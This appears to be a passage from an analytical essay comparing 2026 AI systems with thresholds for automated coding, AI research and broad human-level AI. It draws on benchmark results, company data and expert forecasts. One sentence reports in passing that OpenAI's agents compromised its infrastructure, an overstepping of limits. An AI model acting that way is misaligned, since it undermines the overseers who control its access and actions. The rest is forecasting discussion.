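The rise since March is harder to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to give agents. A doubling of the success rate understates the gain if researchers assigned more ambitious work as the agents improved, and overstates it if they learned to avoid the tasks on which agents fail. For its earlier figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and to estimate how long each task would take a person, which adds further errors.

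In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, Grendel1209 (2026), a reader of the November report, argued that OpenAI's data count against METR's conclusion about Anthropic. Grendel1209 reasoned that OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so a large speed-up from AI should be visible at OpenAI too. Researchers' use of AI there had risen about tenfold since July, and code changes had risen steeply, but the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off.

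One would expect a flat number of experiments if chips are the constraint and agents merely write more code for the same experiments. Research could still be speeding up, however, if experiments are better chosen or fewer of them fail. OpenAI had also restricted its research in the summer after agents compromised its infrastructure, which could have reduced the number of experiments. The flat number is moderate evidence that compute limits what extra research labour can achieve at OpenAI, and weaker evidence about Anthropic, which may have had more chips to spare.

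The companies' records of which research tasks AI does bear more directly on how far they are from full automation. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results. Between January and August, agents did more in every phase, with large increases in monitoring runs and giving technical help, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of their output. Anthropic classifies its research tasks by how far AI has automated them. Mowshowitz cites the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. Such a projection assumes that AI will take over the remaining tasks as readily as the earlier ones, but OpenAI's agents did least in high-level planning, which determines what everyone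 else works on.

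## How the systems of 2026 and earlier forecasts compare with the thresholds

At the end of 2026, AI did much of the work of building AI at Anthropic and OpenAI, but both companies still needed their programmers and researchers. The thresholds for human-level AI range from replacing those programmers to doing every job in the economy.

### Coding and AI research

The narrowest threshold is the Automated Coder (AC). As Lifland and colleagues worded it in August 2026, a leading company with an AC would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI only has to get more done on its own than the engineers would without AI.

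No company has tried either half of that comparison, so the evidence is indirect. METR estimates that GPT-6 Astra completes half of the test tasks that are about a working week long, which suggests that AC is near. OpenAI's own records suggest it is further away, since its agents, working without help, completed only 25% of their assignments to write code for running finished models. If a company had fired its programmers, its researchers would have to help with the other 75%. AC has therefore probably not been met, although unreleased models may be closer to it than public ones.

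No system yet meets the next threshold, AI that can do all AI research, which the AI Futures Project calls SAR and Forethought calls ASARA. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites Anthropic's figure that Claude "led" just over 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. A straight line through those two figures reaches 100% in early 2028. If instead the odds of Claude leading a piece of work keep growing by the same factor every six months, the share passes 90% by February 2027. Two data points are too few to show which curve is right, and work that Claude leads may still need people. The largest remaining gap is in deciding what to work on, where OpenAI's agents contributed least.

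### The Remote Labor Index

Checking AI systems against thresholds that cover all cognitive work, such as TED-AI and Davidson's AGI, requires evidence from work other than software development. One of the broadest tests is *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them bought from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The projects include architectural drawings, video games, animations, product designs and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects took over 100 hours.

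An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer. Three evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional, so evaluators now use their overall judgement. The evaluators agreed with one another 94% of the time.

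In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, passed six of the projects, or 2.5%. These were mostly small jobs, together worth $1,720 out of about $144,000, or 1.2% of the total value. Across all the agents, evaluators judged 46% of submissions poor in quality and 36% incomplete, and 18% contained corrupted files. Some agents delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, or drew a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

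By November 2026, the best score was 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which gives results for four models.

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Scores for whole projects can rise this quickly even if the underlying skills improve more gradually. Suppose a project has 20 steps and a single bad step spoils the result. An agent that gets each step right 83% of the time completes 2.4% of such projects, and one that gets each step right 96% of the time completes 44%. The earlier improvement from 0% to 83% per step would have raised the score on the index by only 2.4 percentage points.

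A score of 41.3% is also closer to the level of a typical freelancer than it looks, because an AI as good as the freelancers would score somewhere between 50% and 100%. If a second freelancer of equal skill did the same projects, their work would be better than the first's as often as it was worse, so they would match or beat the first on at least half of the projects. The exact share would depend on how often clients found the two equally good.

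The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of remote work. It excludes jobs that involve talking to the client, such as tutoring; jobs that involve a team, such as project management; and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. These exclusions probably make AI look better than it is at remote work in general. But Mazeika and colleagues also excluded back-end programming, which AI does well, because evaluators could not easily inspect it in a web browser.

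Each project is also a single job with a complete brief, whereas an employee learns over months what a particular employer wants. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Patel (2026) calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, and argues that such models can produce less because they lack some learning abilities. The index would not detect this weakness. The automation rate also excludes the cost of running the AI, which Mazeika and colleagues measure separately.

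An AI that does worse than an ordinary freelancer on 59% of self-contained projects is well below TED-AI, even if the gap narrowed very quickly in 2026.

### Every occupation

The broadest threshold adds physical work. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo Sim, a test of controlling robots, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. The improvement is large, but the robots are simulated. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo talks with Ege Erdil, who studies the economics of AI. Erdil predicts that during 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. Electricians and nurses do far harder physical work, often in places that would be new to a robot.

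| Threshold | Test | Reading in late 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (AC) | A leading company would sooner lose its programmers than its AI | Half of week-long test tasks completed, but only 25% of OpenAI's jobs writing code for running models completed unaided | Probably not met, but the nearest |
| AI research (SAR, ASARA) | The company no longer needs human researchers | Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's research work in August | Not met |
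| All cognitive work (TED-AI) | As good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 41.3% of Remote Labor Index projects done at least as well as a freelancer | Not met |
| Every occupation | Machines can do every job, including physical ones | 64.9% on a simulated robotics test | Not met, and the furthest away |

### Better than any mathematician, worse than many freelancers

In 2023, language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. As Patel recounts, they could barely solve high-school competition problems in 2024 and won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Early in 2026 they began to solve open problems posed by Paul Erdős, some of which perhaps nobody had seriously attempted. That autumn, OpenAI's AI took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems,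 each with a million-dollar prize, and mathematicians had failed to solve it for decades.

In about two years, AI went from being worse at proving theorems than a good high-school student to being better than the best mathematicians. Chess programs took about thirty years to make a similar climb. The progress in mathematics supports Yudkowsky's view that machines can cross the human range quickly, at least in a subject where a computer can check the answer. But GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's public model, failed nearly four in five freelance projects that autumn.

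Much of the difference probably comes from how easily the work can be checked. A developer can train a model on huge numbers of proofs and tell it with certainty which are correct, but no program can reliably judge whether an animation looks professional. Mazeika and colleagues traced many of the failures in 2025 to agents that could not check and correct their own work, especially in architecture, games and web design, where checking requires looking at and using the result.

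Ord accepts that AI is beginning to automate proof, but sees "very little evidence" that it can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them even less. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a new theory can be worth more than the answer to a particular question. AI companies mainly want methods that make training cheaper or models better, and deep learning has advanced for fifteen years without much new theory. Patel also cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining ideas already known.

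Patel is right that AI research depends less on theory. But checking a proof takes almost no time or compute, while checking a training method takes an experiment, sometimes a very large one. An AI that can try a million approaches to a theorem may be able to run only a few hundred large training experiments. The mathematical results are therefore good evidence about how AI will do on research problems that take few resources to test, such as making code run faster, but much weaker evidence about how well it will choose large experiments.

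Such uneven abilities make a single "human level" hard to define. AI has already passed it if the measure is its best skill. If the measure is an average, the result depends on how the skills are weighted, and weighting them by the wages people earn from them makes proving theorems count for almost nothing. If the definition requires every skill, AI reaches human level only when its weakest skill does. For example, if the last skill AI needs to reach TED-AI is managing a project as well as the best managers, it will already be far better than people at mathematics, and probably at programming. A takeoff measured from that date would look short because much of the rise in ability had already happened.

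An intelligence explosion requires only the skills used in AI research, so knowing how well AI systems perform each of those skills is more useful for forecasting one than any measure of their overall ability.

### Two dates from one survey

Expert surveys usually collect forecasts of when AI will reach the broad thresholds. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task, but 2116 for full automation of every occupation.

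An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 69 years later. Slow adoption cannot explain the gap, because both questions were about what machines would be able to do, not what employers would choose to use.

The most likely explanation is that the two questions make respondents think of different kinds of work. "Every task" suggests problems that AI researchers already give to machines, such as translating a text or writing a program, while "every occupation" suggests surgeons, plumbers and teachers, whose work involves dexterity, responsibility and dealing with people. Respondents who think through a series of jobs are also likely to find one that seems impossible to automate, and one is enough to make their forecast later. The AI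 Futures Project notes that answers in the same survey also differed greatly depending on whether respondents were given a year and asked for a probability, or given a probability and asked for a year.

The 69-year gap therefore shows that the typical answer depends little on a worked-out view of the future, which makes both dates weak evidence about timing. It is not a forecast that occupations will resist automation for 69 years after machines can do their tasks.

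### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much more exact milestone. Its panel of AI experts and superforecasters answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The question was when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, with AGI defined as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

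- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote instead describes the milestone as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This version requires more skill but allows exceptions, so the two versions could be reached at different times.

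The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

People often quote 2050 and 2047 without the condition that AGI arrives at all, which makes the forecasts sound earlier than they are. With an 80% chance of AGI this century and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all, the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is around 2057 on the experts' figures. This is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

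Several features of the milestone push its date later. A single occupation that AI hasn't mastered is enough to delay AGI, and even after AI has mastered them all, someone still has to sell it at an acceptable price and convince half the panel. A forecaster could therefore expect SAR in 2030 and still give a date in the 2040s for this milestone.

However, the panel's short-term forecasts were already too slow. When the survey opened, the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tests was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. If GPT-6 Astra's success rate falls with task length about as steeply as GPT-5's did, its 80% horizon is roughly seven hours. The median expert expected eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028.

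A benchmark of software tasks covers far less than every non-physical occupation, so this does not show that 2050 is wrong. But the panel might well give an earlier date today, because it made its long-term forecast while expecting much slower near-term progress and before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem.

Over the preceding nine months, its members had already raised their forecasts of how much AI will have changed society by 2040. On a ten-point scale, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of the same 264 people, so the rise cannot be due to a change in who answered. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) points out that such a change can move a group's average by itself.

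### Erdil's later date

In November 2026, Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a median of 2040 for "full automation". He gave a chance of around 20% that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%.

They disagree mainly about the software intelligence explosion. Erdil gives it a 10–20% chance of happening within three years because he thinks the evidence does not justify a higher probability. His caution fits the estimates of r, the returns to software research, which are consistent with an explosion happening or not happening.

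Kokotajlo expects that once AI companies have fully automated their research, the AIs will invent better ways to learn, and weaknesses such as the need for large amounts of data will disappear fairly quickly. If he is right, AI that reaches a narrow threshold (SAR) will soon reach a broad one (TED-AI), a step that Tadepalli questioned.

In *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil also based his earlier forecasts of a long wait on slow progress in common sense, acting independently and routine physical tasks. The difficulty of physical tasks is an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with abilities that people find effortless. Movement and perception evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so they may be much more complex than they feel. The 2025 Remote Labor Index results fitted this view well, but the 2026 results show that at least some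 of the gap in ordinary computer work was easier to close.

Erdil's dates are for different milestones, so they are not directly comparable. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil expected full automation of remote work in about 20 years, or around 2045. His podcast forecast of 2055–2060 was for the American economy to grow by more than 5% a year. His November 2026 forecast of "full automation" in 2040 could mean remote work alone or physical work as well. If it means remote work alone, his forecast moved about five years earlier between April 2025 and November 2026. The shift is larger if physical work is included, because that milestone is harder.

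### Why subtracting medians misleads

AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt told Patel in an interview that his median for full automation of AI research was around 2030 or 2031, and his median for AI that beats all humans on the job was around 2033. He thought the second milestone would probably follow within a year of the first, even though his medians were two or three years apart.

Both statements can be true, because the difference between two median dates can differ from the median gap. Suppose there are three equally likely futures, in which AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, 2031 or 2036 and AI beats everyone on the job in 2028, 2033 or 2037 respectively. The median dates, 2031 and 2033, are two years apart, but the gap is only one year in two of the three futures. A forecaster's takeoff speed therefore has to come from a direct question about the gap, not from subtracting one median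 date from the other.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research | 2030 or 2031 |
| Greenblatt | AI beats all humans on the job | About 2033 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |
| Erdil, April 2025 | Full automation of remote work | About 2045 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI by the panel's definition, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
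| Experts, spring 2026 | AGI by the panel's definition, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of every occupation | 2116 |

### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

Anthropic made a much earlier forecast for a very high threshold. In March 2025, it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described such a system as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work independently for days or weeks on anything a person can do at a computer. Developers would be able to run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

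In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (November 2025), Greenblatt found that Anthropic had stated the forecast with varying confidence. A blog post said the company expected powerful AI by early 2027, while the formal submission said only that it "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Amodei wrote in his original essay that it could take much longer. Greenblatt interpreted the forecast as a probability of about 50% and gave his own as 6%.

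To make the forecast testable, Greenblatt listed what powerful AI should be able to do. It should be able to automate AI research almost completely, at a pace at least comparable to human researchers. It should also be able to do nearly all the remote scientific work of any given company or laboratory in most fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. The forecast does not require enough chips to do all of this at once. It fails if AI is obviously incapable of any of these by the start of July 2027.

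Greenblatt also wanted earlier signs, and Anthropic had offered few. Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025, and Greenblatt judged that prediction wrong. The share of code AI writes is also a poor indicator, because Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them only 20–40% faster when it was probably already writing most of the company's code.

Greenblatt therefore worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027. He compressed the sequence of events in *AI 2027* to 60% of its length, because Anthropic's date was earlier than the scenario's and progress was already a few months behind.

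| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Company engineering tasks that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3× | About 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8× | One day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3× | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5× | Many months |
| December 2026 | People no longer needed for engineering | All |
| February 2027 | People no longer needed for AI research | All |

Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look roughly like the row for March. He argued mainly that the timetable required progress far faster than existing trends. He also expected the last stage to be slow, since AI often takes more than a year to go from beating decent professionals to beating all of them.

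AI progressed faster than Greenblatt expected but more slowly than the timetable. He suggested halving METR's time horizon to estimate the length of a company's own engineering tasks that AI can complete. A 40-hour horizon would then mean tasks of 20 hours, or two and a half working days, a length AI was due to pass between March and June under the timetable. AI was due to do all of the engineering by December. OpenAI's agents were still far from that in October, when they completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours.

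Anthropic's staff reported that AI sped up their work by a factor of 4 in April and about 12 in October. These figures are well above the timetable's, though such self-reports probably overstate the speed-up. Greenblatt had also estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, and METR's figures for Anthropic imply that AI had almost exactly that effect in October. His estimate of how engineering speed affects progress held up well, but he had expected engineers to be only 1.75 times as fast by the end of the year.

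In 2026, before those autumn figures, Redwood Research published a revised forecast in which Greenblatt raised his estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. The update does not support Anthropic's forecast, which has a date more than a year and a half earlier and requires AI to do much more than AI research.

Part of Amodei's description has already come true, since AI can prove theorems that no mathematician could. The rest depends on fields where progress has been slower. The July 2027 test may be inconclusive. If AI has taken over AI research by then but still cannot do most remote office jobs, Greenblatt's condition for clear failure will not be met, but the system will not be the powerful AI that Anthropic described.
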